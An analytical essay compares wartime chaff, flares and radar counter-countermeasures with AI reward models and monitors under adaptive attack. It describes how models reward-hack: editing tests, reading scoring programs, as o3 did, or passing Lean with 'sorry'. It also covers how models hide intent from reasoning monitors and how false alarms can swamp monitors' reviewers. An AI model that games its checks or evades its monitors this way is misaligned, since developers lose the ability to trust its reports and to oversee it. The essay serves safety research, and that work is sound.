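# Flares, chaff and missile seekers: lessons for AI monitors and reward models under adaptive attack

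## Background: how seekers, reward models and monitors are fooled

Chaff and flares are decoys that an aircraft or ship releases to draw a radar or guided missile away from itself. Chaff is a cloud of thin reflective strips that returns a radar echo like that of an aircraft or ship. A flare burns and gives off more infrared radiation than the aircraft it protects. The Royal Air Force first used chaff in operations over Hamburg in July 1943. European Security & Defence's *Countermeasures against SAMs and AAMs* (2025) recounts the long cycle of measure and countermeasure since then between aircraft and the weapons used against them.

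AI developers rely on reward models and monitors, which have a related weakness. A reward model scores AI outputs, and developers train or select another model to raise those scores. A monitor reads an AI's outputs, actions or reasoning and flags misconduct. Like a missile's seeker (the part that finds the target and guides the missile to it), both reach a verdict from a few measurable features, and the other side benefits when that verdict is wrong. The military contest has a much longer history. *Electronic and Information Warfare*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), calls the struggle over the electromagnetic spectrum the first area of electronic security in which attack and defence evolved together for a long period, with capable and motivated opponents.

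### What radars and heat seekers measure

A radar transmits radio pulses and picks up their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. A Doppler radar also measures the object's speed towards or away from the antenna by comparing the frequencies of the outgoing and returning signals. These measurements don't prove that the object is an aircraft, but an operator or a circuit classifies it as one because few other things in the sky return a similar echo.

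Chaff made that inference unsafe. It consisted of strips of conducting foil cut to half the radar's wavelength. By Anderson's figure, Allied aircraft were dropping 2,000 tons of it a day towards the end of the Second World War. Modern chaff is made of metal-coated fibres, and billions of them fit into a small space, according to *Introduction to Airborne Radar, Second Edition*.

A heat-seeking missile transmits nothing and instead detects the infrared radiation that warm objects emit. This radiation has longer wavelengths than visible light, and hotter objects emit more of it. A radar has to illuminate its target, which can warn the target, but a pilot's first sign of a heat-seeking missile may be the flash of its launch, with a few seconds left to respond. White (2012) makes this comparison in *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures*, an introduction to the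 subject that the US Navy published for a general audience.

The missile's detector responds to irradiance, the radiant power that arrives on each unit of its surface. If a source has intensity $I$ and lies at range $R$, then, leaving aside what the air absorbs, the irradiance is

$$E = \frac{I}{R^2}.$$

A flare that has just left the aircraft is at nearly the same range as the aircraft, so $R$ cancels out of the comparison. That leaves the ratio of their intensities in the detector's wavelength band, and the flare designer controls the flare's intensity.

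To steer, a missile needs the target's direction, which it can't get from irradiance alone. In most early seekers, the radiation first passed through a reticle, a small spinning disk with clear and opaque spokes on one half. As the disk turned, the target's image flickered on the detector, and the timing of the flicker showed which side of the seeker's axis the target was on. Designers also made the spokes about as wide as the image of a distant aircraft, so that a small image flickered fully while a sunlit cloud covered several spokes at once and flickered only partly. The electronics could then suppress most of the cloud's signal.

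The spoke pattern relies on an early example of a discriminant, a measurable feature that separates a target from other things, in this case size. It worked fairly well against clouds, which do not adapt to the reticle. It did not work against flares, because a distant flare's image is as small as a distant aircraft's. The flare is brighter, so the tracking point shifts towards it, and the seeker's narrow field of view follows the flare as it falls behind the aircraft. Most heat-seeking missiles cannot search for a target again after launch, so an aircraft that has left the field of view is safe from that missile.

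### How one countermeasure leads to the next

A countermeasure is anything that defeats a seeker or radar, such as a decoy or a jammer (a transmitter that feeds false signals into the receiver). A counter-countermeasure is a change to the seeker or radar that lets it resist a countermeasure. Anderson follows one chain of countermeasures and counter-countermeasures through several steps.

Many radars have a range gate, a circuit that accepts only echoes from a certain band of distances. A jammer on the aircraft can send fake echoes stronger than the real one, so that the gate follows them, and then shift their timing until the gate no longer contains the aircraft. Radar designers responded by randomly varying the interval between pulses. The jammer could no longer predict a pulse and had to wait for each one before replying, so its fake echoes always arrived after the real one and appeared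 farther away than the aircraft. The radar could then reject them by following only the first echo to return. A jammer can counter this by using enough power to capture the receiver's automatic gain control, or by sending a pulse long enough to cover every possible timing.

Each step here exploits a particular property of the step before it. We can conclude only that the radar at the end of the chain is harder to deceive with this one trick. New tests also introduce their own errors. Testing for realistic acceleration is reasonable, because real aircraft accelerate within certain limits and simple false echoes often do not. But the MiG-29, a Soviet fighter, could slow down in level flight more sharply than some radar designers had anticipated, so its pilots could break a radar's lock by causing it to reject a real aircraft as a false echo.

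White regards the contest between missiles and countermeasures as endless. He holds that every missile design can be defeated "given time and information", but adds that the people who would have to counter newer missiles do not know many of their details.

### Reward models, monitors and the search for a high score

What people want from a chatbot is hard to write down as a formula, and asking them about every answer is slow. Developers therefore collect human or AI judgements of sample answers and train a reward model to predict them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes $r^{\star}(x,y)$ for the true worth of an output $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ for the score that stands in for it. The difference is the proxy gap:

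$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y).$$

Rearranging gives $\tilde{r} = r^{\star} - \Delta$. An output can earn a high score because it is good, or because $\Delta$ is strongly negative, which means the reward model overrates it. A search for high scores will favor both kinds of output.

The simplest such search is best-of-K selection, in which a model generates $K$ candidate outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose four drafts of a summary have true qualities of 7, 6, 5 and 3. The reward model scores the first three correctly but overrates the last by five points, perhaps because it is long and sounds confident, so the worst draft is selected with a score of 8. Reinforcement learning goes further by adjusting the model itself to produce high-scoring kinds of output more often. If flattery scores well, for example, the chatbot flatters more. Both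 procedures are optimizers, meaning that they search for outputs that score well with an evaluator, a term that covers reward models, monitors and AI judges. Early in training, the score and the true quality tend to rise together. Overoptimization is the later stage, when pushing the score higher makes true quality worse.

A flare designer means to deceive the seeker, but an optimizer can exploit an evaluator without any such intention. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the gap between score and quality as a property of the evaluator, whatever the optimizer intends. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, and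 that exploiting the reward model is part of what this training rewards.

Monitors look for misconduct. For example, a monitor might read the reasoning that a coding agent writes before it acts, and flag a plan to alter the tests so that a broken program passes. Training can make this kind of monitoring less reliable. Researchers quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* found that optimizing a model's written reasoning to meet set criteria, such as not thinking about cheating, leaves some misbehaviour in place and can cause the model to hide its intent.

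Because a single evaluator makes mistakes, developers often combine several into an ensemble. For example, three reward models might score the same answer, and the developer takes the average or the lowest score. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that evaluators trained on related data can share a mistake (a common-mode error), which averaging does not remove. Military engineers face a different problem when they combine sensors. Anderson observes that scrambling fighters whenever either the radar or the infrared sensor shows a blip causes more false alarms, while waiting for both makes it easier for the enemy to jam one sensor or sneak through.

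An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts to fool a particular defence. For example, *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes how email spammers evaded filters by adding random noise patterns to their images, and how the filters' designers turned to classifiers that learned from low-level visual features.

### The correspondence, and two ways to fail

| | Missile | Reward model | Monitor |
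|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Seeker | Reward model | Monitor |
| What it should recognise | Aircraft | Good output | Misconduct |
| What scores without being it (the decoy) | Flare or chaff | Bad output with a high score | Harmless action that raises a flag |
| Who or what searches for its errors | Decoy designer | Reinforcement learning or best-of-K selection | A model in training, or a person who wants misconduct to pass |
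| The costly failure | The seeker follows the flare and loses the aircraft | A bad output wins | Misconduct passes as harmless |

A seeker that turns towards a flare accepts a false target and, because it can follow only one track, loses the aircraft. In AI systems, either of these errors can occur without the other.

A reward model causes harm when it gives a bad output a high score, much as a missile seeker fails when it follows a flare. That error is enough on its own, because best-of-K selection then delivers the output to the user, or reinforcement learning produces more outputs like it. This can happen even if the reward model still scores good outputs correctly.

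When a monitor is fooled, the harm comes from misconduct it mistakes for harmless behaviour, much as a seeker misses an aircraft among decoys. But a model that hides its intent doesn't need a decoy. It only has to make its misconduct look less like misconduct, so suppression is a closer analogy than flares. In suppression, which White lists ahead of warning receivers and countermeasures, engineers reduce the aircraft's own emissions so that a missile can detect it only at shorter range.

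In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction for an enemy facing AI-run sensors. Stealth causes false negatives, in which the system misses a real object, and decoys cause false positives, in which it reports an object that is not there. Decoys can also aid concealment, because a flood of false alarms occupies the human reviewers, at least until the defender has to ignore the AI system. The decoy comparison applies directly to a monitor whose flags go to a small team of people, since that team can be overwhelmed in the same way.

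The table can mislead because the evaluator is on the attacker's side in one case and the defender's in the other. A missile seeker guides the attacker's weapon, and a flare that fools it may save a crew. An AI monitor or reward model belongs to developers who want a system to behave well, and fooling it does the harm. The comparison concerns only structure, not who is in the right, so an adaptive attack on a monitor corresponds to the defence of an aircraft.

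### Earlier comparisons, and what the public record leaves out

Parts of this comparison have already been published, and the closest precedent is the RAND report by Zhang and colleagues. They propose the US military's experience with electronic warfare in the Second World War as a reference point for AI that an enemy may be able to defeat. The lesson they draw is to notice quickly when a system has failed and to replace it quickly. They also measured how much an attacker's knowledge matters, using a simple image classifier with 73 percent accuracy. An attacker with complete knowledge of the classifier cut its accuracy to 8 percent. An attacker who had to gather separate training data and guessed the classifier's design wrongly still cut it to 18 percent. They warn that results will vary from model to model, and they judge such attacks hard to design and deploy in the field. Their study covers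 only attempts to hide objects and leaves decoys to future work.

Anderson applies military ideas about decoys and jamming to fake news and troll farms. The FAR.AI essay describes a main model that exploits the helper models meant to train or check it, but does not discuss missiles. No published work appears to compare missile seekers with reward models or monitors.

The military half rests on declassified and unclassified sources, which leave out much of the performance data. White's report, for example, supplements courses that the Navy teaches at a classified level, and its foreword limits it to general principles and pictures already in the public domain. Its infrared images show F-4 and F-14 aircraft, which the United States no longer flies. Even the exact wavelength band of a seeker is classified once it is linked to a specific missile. Public sources can show why a type of flare defeats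 a type of seeker and roughly in what order the designs appeared. They seldom give success rates, so any claim that a particular discriminant saved or lost a certain share of missiles would be guesswork.

The classified figures may also have weaknesses. In field and flight tests, engineers point a captive seeker at a real aircraft that releases real flares, but the seeker never closes on its target as a missile in flight would. Simulations model that approach, but they need test data to validate them stage by stage. White expects effectiveness testing to remain the greatest challenge in the field, and calls attempts to quantify effectiveness increasingly difficult, expensive and "sometimes, questionable".

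## Chaff against radar, and tests that are costly to fake

### Hamburg, July 1943

Chaff strips are cut to half the radar's wavelength, so they resonate with its pulses and return a far stronger echo than their size would suggest. The German Würzburg radar, which aimed anti-aircraft guns and searchlights, worked at a wavelength of 53.6 cm, so the British cut strips of about 27 cm and code-named them Window. According to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Electronics Warfare* (1945), an official US account of radar countermeasures, a bundle of several thousand strips weighed less than two ounces and returned about the same echo as a bomber.

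The Royal Air Force first dropped Window on the night of 24–25 July 1943, on its way to Hamburg. O'Dell, in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, puts the force at 746 bombers and the quantity at 92 million strips, or about 123,000 per aircraft. The echoes resembled those of 11,000 bombers. Würzburg operators could not pick out the real bombers, so the guns, the searchlights and the ground controllers guiding night fighters no longer received their positions. The fighters' own Lichtenstein radar failed too, because it worked at a similar wavelength.

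The RAF lost 1.5 percent of the force that night, compared with 7.2 percent in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather in July 1942. The comparison is weak because the RAF had changed its aircraft, navigation and tactics in the year between the raids. But the difference is large, and German radar operators and British bomber crews described the same collapse of the defences. The RAF had suspended its usual jamming of German fighter radio so that listeners in Britain could hear how the controllers coped, and they heard panic.

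The RAF lost 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 percent of its bombers in three more raids on Hamburg within ten days. The Germans recovered mainly by relying less on Würzburg. Controllers broadcast a running commentary on the whole stream of bombers instead of steering each fighter to one bomber. The chaff itself helped to reveal the stream's route. By early 1944 most night fighters carried SN-2, a radar with a wavelength of about 3.3 m, and the existing strips had little effect on it. Some night-fighter crews also homed on the bombers' radar transmissions. In January 1944 the RAF's average losses over Germany reached 6.3 percent.

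The guns still needed Würzburg radar. On the night of 24–25 March 1944, strong winds dispersed both the chaff and the bombers, and O'Dell attributes 50 of that night's 72 losses to radar-guided guns. Some of those bombers might have been lost even if the chaff had not dispersed, since they no longer had the protection of their formation.

### Why both sides had held chaff back

Both sides knew about chaff before 1943. The RAF had kept Window, its name for chaff, in reserve for more than a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah*, and a first-person Bomber Command account in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips* describes repeated requests to use it. The British held back for fear that the Germans would pick up the fallen strips, measure them and drop similar ones over Britain. Churchill approved their use only after British engineers had modified their own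 radars to limit the effect.

German leaders had the same fear, as the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* notes, but handled it differently. *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA* (Price, 1985) reprints a US laboratory report of June 1945 based on German prisoners and documents. According to the report, German researchers studied chaff in 1940, found it alarmingly effective, stopped the work and kept the results secret. In 1942, by O'Dell's account, Göring forbade further experiments, including any on how to counter it.

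Some people worked on the problem regardless. *Düppel considerations*, a web page named after the German code word for chaff, reproduces a timeline from a German wartime document. The timeline includes a call for immediate countermeasures in October 1942 and a January 1943 test-station report that recommended a Doppler technique. The US report credits two researchers with inventing the first German fix, Würzlaus, within two weeks of the Hamburg raid. The timeline lists a demonstration on 10 August, sixteen days after the raid. Both accounts can be roughly right if the researchers were finishing an idea others had already proposed.

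General Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, later thought the British had timed Window perfectly. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, he believed German industry could have built many chaff-resistant radars if the attack had come earlier, but had almost no spare capacity by July 1943. Nobody can check that judgement now. The long wait is also a poor guide to how fast either side could adapt, since both chose to wait.

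### Telling an aircraft from foil

In Price's example, an anti-aircraft shell takes about 19 seconds to reach a bomber at 20,000 feet. The bomber flies more than a mile in that time, so the gunners have to aim well ahead of it. Their radar must track that one aircraft accurately for long enough to predict its path, which is hard when foil surrounds it.

Foil does differ from an aircraft in one obvious way: it has no engine. Air resistance stops a strip almost as soon as it leaves the bomber, and from then on it drifts with the wind. The Doppler effect makes this difference measurable. If an object approaches the radar at speed $v$, the path out and back shortens by $2v$ each second. Every wavelength $\lambda$ of shortening adds one cycle to the echo, so its frequency rises by

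$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda}.$$

For a Würzburg radar, with a wavelength of $\lambda = 0.536$ m, an aircraft closing at 100 m/s produces a Doppler shift of about 373 Hz, compared with about 37 Hz for chaff drifting towards the radar at 10 m/s.

These shifts are tiny compared with the radar's frequency of about 560 million hertz, and a single pulse of two millionths of a second is far too short to reveal them. A radar can detect them by comparing one pulse with the next. A Würzburg sent 3,750 pulses a second, and between two pulses the aircraft's echo moves through about 36 degrees of its cycle, while the chaff's moves through less than 4 degrees. An ordinary Würzburg could not use this difference because each pulse started at a random point in the cycle. Würzlaus locked the transmitter to a small, steady oscillator, which gave every echo a common reference. On the operator's screen, the chaff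 then stayed nearly still while the aircraft's echo changed from pulse to pulse and blurred.

Nürnberg instead relied on the regular rise and fall in echo strength that a turning propeller causes and foil does not. It turned this variation into sound for the operator to listen for. Its designers had hoped to aim guns with it, but it was not accurate enough. When dense chaff defeated Würzlaus, operators used Nürnberg to keep the radar roughly on target until a gap in the cloud let them take an accurate reading.

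Most of what follows on the German devices comes from Price and the US report that he reprints.

| Device | Introduced | Method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Würzlaus | Autumn 1943 | Doppler comparison of successive pulses | Slow to retune after a change of frequency |
| Nürnberg | Autumn 1943 | Sound of the propeller's effect on the echo | Too inaccurate to aim guns |
| Taunus | Autumn 1943 | Filter that removed slowly varying clutter | Useful only in thin chaff |
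| Tastlaus | Late 1944 | Doppler comparison that needed no retuning | Arrived when jamming was already very strong |
| K-Laus | Winter 1944–45 | Finer separation of Doppler frequencies | Few sets, and very vulnerable to noise jamming |

### How well the fixes worked

Under ideal conditions, an operator with Würzlaus could track an aircraft through chaff echoes three times as large as the aircraft's own. K-Laus raised this to 15 to 20 times. Within three months of Hamburg, 60 percent of all Würzburg radars had the first fixes (Würzlaus, Taunus and Nürnberg).

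Allied intelligence at first thought little of these devices because they shortened the radar's range. According to a wartime US radar magazine transcribed in *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)*, prisoners captured in Normandy changed that view by describing the devices as valuable. Nearly all the Würzburgs around Cherbourg had at least one.

Several things limited the devices' performance in the field. Wind moved the chaff, which gave it a Doppler shift, and in spring 1944 a few sets received an attachment called Windlaus that let the operator compensate. A bomber's course also mattered, because an aircraft has no closing speed at the moment it passes closest to the radar, however fast it flies. Above all, the devices needed skilled operators. The Luftwaffe made training films and flew practice raids with chaff, but from the end of 1943 the army took many of the experienced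 operators, and their replacements had only brief training.

The Allies could also drop more chaff. The US Eighth Air Force used 40 tons in February 1944 and 355 tons in May. German operators seemed to be coping by early summer, but the Allies kept increasing the quantity until even Würzlaus failed most of the time.

Noise jamming made chaff harder to counter. An American transmitter called Carpet covered the echoes with noise on the radar's own frequency. A good Würzburg crew could change frequency in under a minute and then track for about three minutes before the jamming caught up. But Würzlaus needed delicate retuning after every change, so a crew that avoided the noise lost its protection against chaff. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy found that this problem was general, since devices that countered either Carpet or Window (chaff) left the radars open to the other. Tastlaus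 removed the conflict, but it reached the field in quantity only in November 1944, a month after a sudden increase in Carpet jamming.

The US report concluded that chaff and noise together cut radar-controlled gunfire to roughly a quarter of its normal effectiveness. That estimate is based mostly on prisoners' memories. Fifteen Würzburg operators estimated how often they could still track, with answers ranging from never to 80 percent and averaging 30 percent. General von Rantzau gave figures that were closer to a measurement. Around Berlin in early 1945, the guns used about 800 rounds for each aircraft shot down in favourable conditions and about 3,000 in unfavourable ones, a ratio of 27 percent. The report itself cautions against taking the percentages at face value.

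The figure of a quarter also applies to the last winter of the war, when crews faced both countermeasures at their strongest, so it is a poor measure of the Doppler test alone. Witnesses disagreed about how much chaff contributed. The scientist Elbe thought that heavy chaff alone cut the chance of a hit to a fifth. General Veith, who ran the anti-aircraft schools, said that gunners had partly overcome chaff before the heavy noise jamming of October 1944. The most striking result came from a trial in Hannover, where two batteries with K-Laus shot down 12 aircraft in two months, while two ordinary batteries usually shot down none. An officer who described the trial thought that most of these successes came at night, when there was less noise jamming. By early 1945 German scientists believed they had solved the chaff problem, and their only practical answer to noise was to move to much shorter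 wavelengths.

### From Würzlaus to pulse-Doppler radar

After the war, engineers gave the comparison of pulses to a circuit. In the simplest kind of moving-target indication, the radar stores each echo and subtracts it from the next, so that an object at rest cancels itself. If the radar sends $F$ pulses a second, an echo of amplitude 1 and Doppler shift $f$ leaves a remainder of

$$r = 2\left|\sin\frac{\pi f}{F}\right|.$$

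With the Würzburg's pulse rate and the two speeds used above, subtraction leaves about 0.61 of the aircraft's echo and about 0.06 of the chaff's, so the aircraft's echo becomes ten times stronger relative to the chaff's. The improvement is smaller with real chaff, because turbulence and winds at different heights make the strips move at different speeds.

The radar also cancels the echo from a fast aircraft when $f$ equals $F$, because the echo moves through exactly one full cycle between pulses and so looks the same as one from a stationary object. The speeds at which this happens are called blind speeds. For a radar with a wavelength of 3 cm and 2,000 pulses a second, they are 30 m/s and every multiple of it. Designers address this by varying the pulse rate.

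A pulse-Doppler radar measures the Doppler shift itself. It collects a long train of pulses and sorts the echoes from each distance into narrow frequency bands, each corresponding to a range of closing speeds. Chaff echoes fall in the bands near the wind's speed, and the radar can track a fast aircraft in another band even if the cloud's echo is much stronger.

Pilots can counter this by flying across the radar beam. Only motion along the line to the radar produces a Doppler shift, so the aircraft then has almost none, and the radar's filters discard it along with the chaff and the ground. The manoeuvre demands precision, because an aircraft at 250 m/s has to stay within about 2.3 degrees of a right angle to the beam to keep its closing speed below 10 m/s. It also cannot approach the radar during the manoeuvre, and a second radar in another direction will usually still measure a large shift.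 Pilots therefore combine the turn with chaff. For a few seconds the cloud and the aircraft have similar closing speeds, and the radar may track the cloud instead.

Jamming can also work, as it did over Germany, because noise prevents the receiver from measuring small shifts in frequency. A subtler method combines jamming with chaff. The aircraft receives the radar's signal, shifts its frequency to match the echo from a fast target, and transmits it at the chaff cloud. The foil scatters the signal back, so the radar receives an echo from the cloud with an aircraft's Doppler shift. The aircraft needs a receiver, a transmitter and enough power to illuminate the cloud, but the strips no longer have to move.

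### Chaff at sea

Speed is much less useful for separating chaff from ships than from aircraft. A ship at 30 knots moves at about 15 m/s, and foil in a fresh wind may drift at 10 m/s. If both move directly towards a missile whose seeker uses a 3 cm wavelength, their echoes differ in frequency by about 330 Hz. The echo from an aircraft at 100 m/s would differ from that of the same foil by 6,000 Hz. A slower ship, or one that sails across the missile's path, can approach the missile more slowly than the chaff does.

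Ships fire chaff from launchers, and a chaff cloud can match a warship's radar echo. A crew can place clouds at a distance before the missile's seeker has chosen a target, in the hope that it chooses one of them. If the seeker is already tracking the ship, the crew fires chaff close by, so that the ship and the cloud fall within the same range gate. The ship then steers away while the seeker follows the stronger echo.

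The Israeli navy learned that it needed this in October 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made Styx missiles. By the October 1973 war, its small missile boats carried chaff and jammers. They sank five Syrian vessels off Latakia and three Egyptian missile boats off Baltim. By the usual count, the Syrian and Egyptian navies fired more than fifty Styx missiles during the war and hit no Israeli missile boats.

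It is less clear how much of that was due to chaff. The Israeli boats also jammed the missiles' radars, shot at the missiles, and were smaller and more agile than the *Eilat*, and their opponents often fired from long range. But a seeker good enough to sink an unprepared destroyer failed completely six years later against crews who had planned for it.

In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina had five air-launched Exocet missiles. On 4 May its pilots fired two, and one hit HMS *Sheffield*, which had launched no chaff. On 25 May they fired two more towards a group of British ships. The warships launched chaff, but the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a requisitioned container ship that carried none, was hit and later sank. A common account holds that chaff drew the missiles away from the frigate *Ambuscade* and they then found the container ship, but historians differ on the missiles' exact paths and on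 whether one or both struck. If that account is right, the chaff saved the frigate but led to the loss of the container ship, because a seeker can keep searching after it flies through a cloud of foil.

Argentine pilots fired the last of the five missiles on 30 May. Argentina has long maintained that the attack damaged the carrier HMS *Invincible*, which Britain denies, and British accounts vary on whether chaff or gunfire stopped the missile. The attack on *Sheffield* is evidence about readiness rather than the effectiveness of chaff. The campaign had too few shots, and they differed too much, to give a success rate for naval chaff.

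### What it costs to pass a test

A test for telling targets from decoys lasts when a decoy that passes it costs nearly as much as the real thing. Echo strength was a poor test because it was so cheap to imitate. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy valued 450 four-engined bombers at about $150 million, or some $330,000 each, and two ounces of foil matched the echo of one bomber. Closing speed was a better test because a strip of foil would need an engine, fuel and wings to keep moving at 100 m/s, which would make it a small aircraft.

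How hard a test is to fake depends on the target as well as the test. A Doppler filter that separates chaff from a bomber is little help to a missile aimed at a ship, because a ship moves hardly faster than the wind that carries the chaff. The difficulty also changes with technology. Speed became easier to fake once an aircraft could illuminate a chaff cloud with a signal that gave it a false Doppler shift. Later heat seekers compared colours, which raises the same question of how hard those colours were to fake.

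An opponent may also get past a test without faking the signal it looks for. The Allies drowned the receiver in noise by dropping more foil, without ever making it fly like a bomber, and later pilots turned to remove their own closing speed. The relevant difficulty is therefore that of the easiest way to cause a wrong verdict, which may bypass the test itself.

Defense also takes resources. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy estimated that about half of Germany's engineers in very high radio frequencies, some 4,000 people, were working on anti-jamming devices, while about a tenth as many Americans worked on countermeasures. At the end of the war, the Germans had 13 such devices in service and 19 in development. Much of that effort went into keeping the Würzburg radar usable, when a radar with a shorter wavelength would have escaped the existing jamming. A test that is hard to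 fake can still be a poor use of effort if it protects an instrument that has other weaknesses.

### Proof checkers and hidden tests as rewards

A reward model that favours long, confident answers is like a radar that measures only echo strength. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a stricter check instead. For reasoning tasks, the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for correct final answers and programs that passed tests. The *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025) explains that the company avoided neural reward models there because large-scale reinforcement learning might exploit them.

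A proof checker is the closest thing to a test that can't be faked. The widely used checker Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A model can earn the reward for a stated theorem only by proving it, because any imitation that passed the check would itself be a proof. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system with rewards of this kind. For the narrow question of whether the stated theorem follows from its assumptions, the proxy gap between score and true worth is practically zero.

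A model can still pass a proof checker without solving the intended problem. Somebody has to translate the original problem into formal language, and a mistake in the translation can make the problem trivial. For example, if the translation includes two contradictory assumptions, anything can be proved from them. Lean also lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or declare a new axiom. A training system that checked only whether the file compiled would reward an empty proof. Developers can catch this automatically by listing the axioms behind each finished proof. Checking that a formal statement means what its author intended is harder to automate, so a strong optimizer is more likely to gain unearned rewards from translation mistakes.

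Test suites are easier to fool. A suite runs a program on set inputs and compares the results with the right answers. If a model can read the suite, it can write a program that recognises those inputs and returns the stored answers, which may take less work than solving the problem. If the model can edit the suite, it can pass with even less work.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how readily models take such shortcuts. The researchers changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so a program that followed the instructions would fail and every pass counted as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in one version, built from real software projects. Because these tasks offered no honest way to pass, that figure doesn't show how often the model cheats in everyday use. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost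 to zero, but models also did worse on the ordinary, solvable tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at tasks that did have honest solutions. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30 percent) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 percent) at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the difference was probably because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one of these, o3 was asked to write a faster program, but it searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned that. Both studies tested models from 2025, and the rates for later models may be quite different. The effect of seeing the test is the more durable result, because it makes a good score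 easier to fake for any model that tries.

Hiding a test suite makes cheating harder, but a long search can still find a faulty program that passes. Suppose a faulty program gives wrong answers on 5 percent of inputs, and the hidden suite has 100 inputs drawn at random. The program passes with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. If a model submits 1,000 such programs, each with its own independent errors, at least one will pass with probability of about 99.7 percent. Best-of-K selection will keep that program if no correct one is available, and reinforcement learning will reward whatever produced it. A decoy designer almost never gets that many scored attempts against the enemy's actual seeker.

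The developer can respond with a second hidden suite that is not used in the search. Another 100 random inputs would reject the lucky program with 99.4 percent probability, as long as nobody feeds the result back into training. But a program that fails on one input in 10,000 would pass a suite of that size 99 percent of the time, and if an attacker can choose that input, random testing gives hardly any protection.

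## Flares against single-band heat seekers, and optimizing against one reward model

A strip of foil could not easily imitate an aircraft's speed. Early heat-seeking missiles, however, relied mainly on brightness in one infrared band, and a flare small enough to hold in one hand could outshine a jet engine in that band.

### How a spin-scan seeker follows heat

Most early missiles used a spin-scan tracker. In White's description, a ring-shaped mirror collects infrared radiation and reflects it to a smaller mirror, which focuses an image of the scene onto the spinning reticle. A single detector behind the reticle measures only how much radiation gets through at each instant and does not form a picture.

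In White's example, the reticle has five spokes on one half and turns 100 times a second. The radiation flickers at 1,000 cycles a second while the spokes sweep across the target's image, and stops flickering while the plain half covers it. The detector's signal is therefore a series of bursts, one per turn, whose timing gives the target's direction. A filter tuned to 1,000 cycles a second removes most other signals. A target exactly at the centre produces no flicker.

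The telescope spins too, so it acts as a gyroscope and keeps pointing the same way when the missile's body twists. A servo (a motor that works to cancel a measured error) tilts the telescope until the bursts fade and the target is back at the centre. A second servo moves the missile's wings to keep the direction to the target constant. Sailors know that they will collide with another ship if it stays on the same bearing as it gets closer, and the missile uses the same principle to meet whatever the telescope is following.

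With only one detector, the seeker cannot keep two sources apart. Their signals add together, and the servo settles at a point between them. To a first approximation, that point is the average of their positions weighted by intensity. If the aircraft has intensity $I_a$ and position $x_a$, and the flare has intensity $I_f$ and position $x_f$, the aim point is

$$x = \frac{I_a x_a + I_f x_f}{I_a + I_f}.$$

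For a flare four times as bright as the aircraft, this puts the aim point 80 percent of the way from the aircraft to the flare. Suppose, for illustration, that the seeker's field of view extends 2 degrees to each side of its axis. When the flare is 1 degree from the aircraft, the axis is 0.8 degrees from the aircraft and 0.2 from the flare. When they are 2.5 degrees apart, the aircraft is at the edge of the field of view and the flare is only 0.5 degrees from the centre. If they separate further, only the flare remains in view, and the servo centres on it. At a range of 1 km, a separation of 2.5 degrees is about 44 metres.

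Making the flare brighter soon brings little benefit. A flare nine times as bright as the aircraft pushes the aircraft out of view at a separation of 2.2 degrees instead of 2.5, and no flare, however bright, can do so at less than 2 degrees. If the flare and the aircraft are equally bright, they reach opposite edges of the field of view at the same time, while a dimmer flare leaves before the aircraft does.

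A real seeker departs from this average in two ways. First, its response to a source rises with distance from the centre, peaks, and then falls towards the edge. Once the aircraft passes the peak, its pull on the aim point weakens as it moves out, so White treats the flare as having drawn the seeker away from that point on. Second, the reticle affects how the signals from two sources combine. In *F-4B and F-8 Flare Effectiveness Against the ATOLL Missile (AA-2)*, Toothman and Loughmiller (1971) modelled a Soviet copy of the American Sidewinder whose reticle had a checkerboard of 15 rings. Two equally bright sources in neighbouring rings could cancel each other's flicker and give no steering signal. The 80 percent figure is therefore an idealisation, although the seeker still tends to follow the brighter source.

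### Four requirements for a flare

White lists what a flare must do against a seeker without decoy rejection. The flare must do all of this from every viewing angle and at every speed and altitude at which the aircraft operates.

| Requirement | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| Intensity: outshine the aircraft in the seeker's band | The aim point stays closer to the aircraft |
| Rise time: reach that intensity while still close to the aircraft | The flare leaves the field of view before it can attract the seeker |
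| Burn time: keep burning until the aircraft is out of view | The seeker returns to the aircraft |
| Separation rate: move away no faster than the seeker can turn | The flare crosses the field of view before the seeker can follow |

Much of this predates aircraft flares. In *Nonelectronic Countermeasures for Infrared Guided Missiles Part III*, Saunders, Smith and Fox (1950) set out similar conditions for decoys to protect ships. The decoy had to emit at least as much as the ship, stay in the same field of view and burn for about 30 seconds. They calculated that a compact decoy with about the same area as the ship would need to be only a few degrees hotter.

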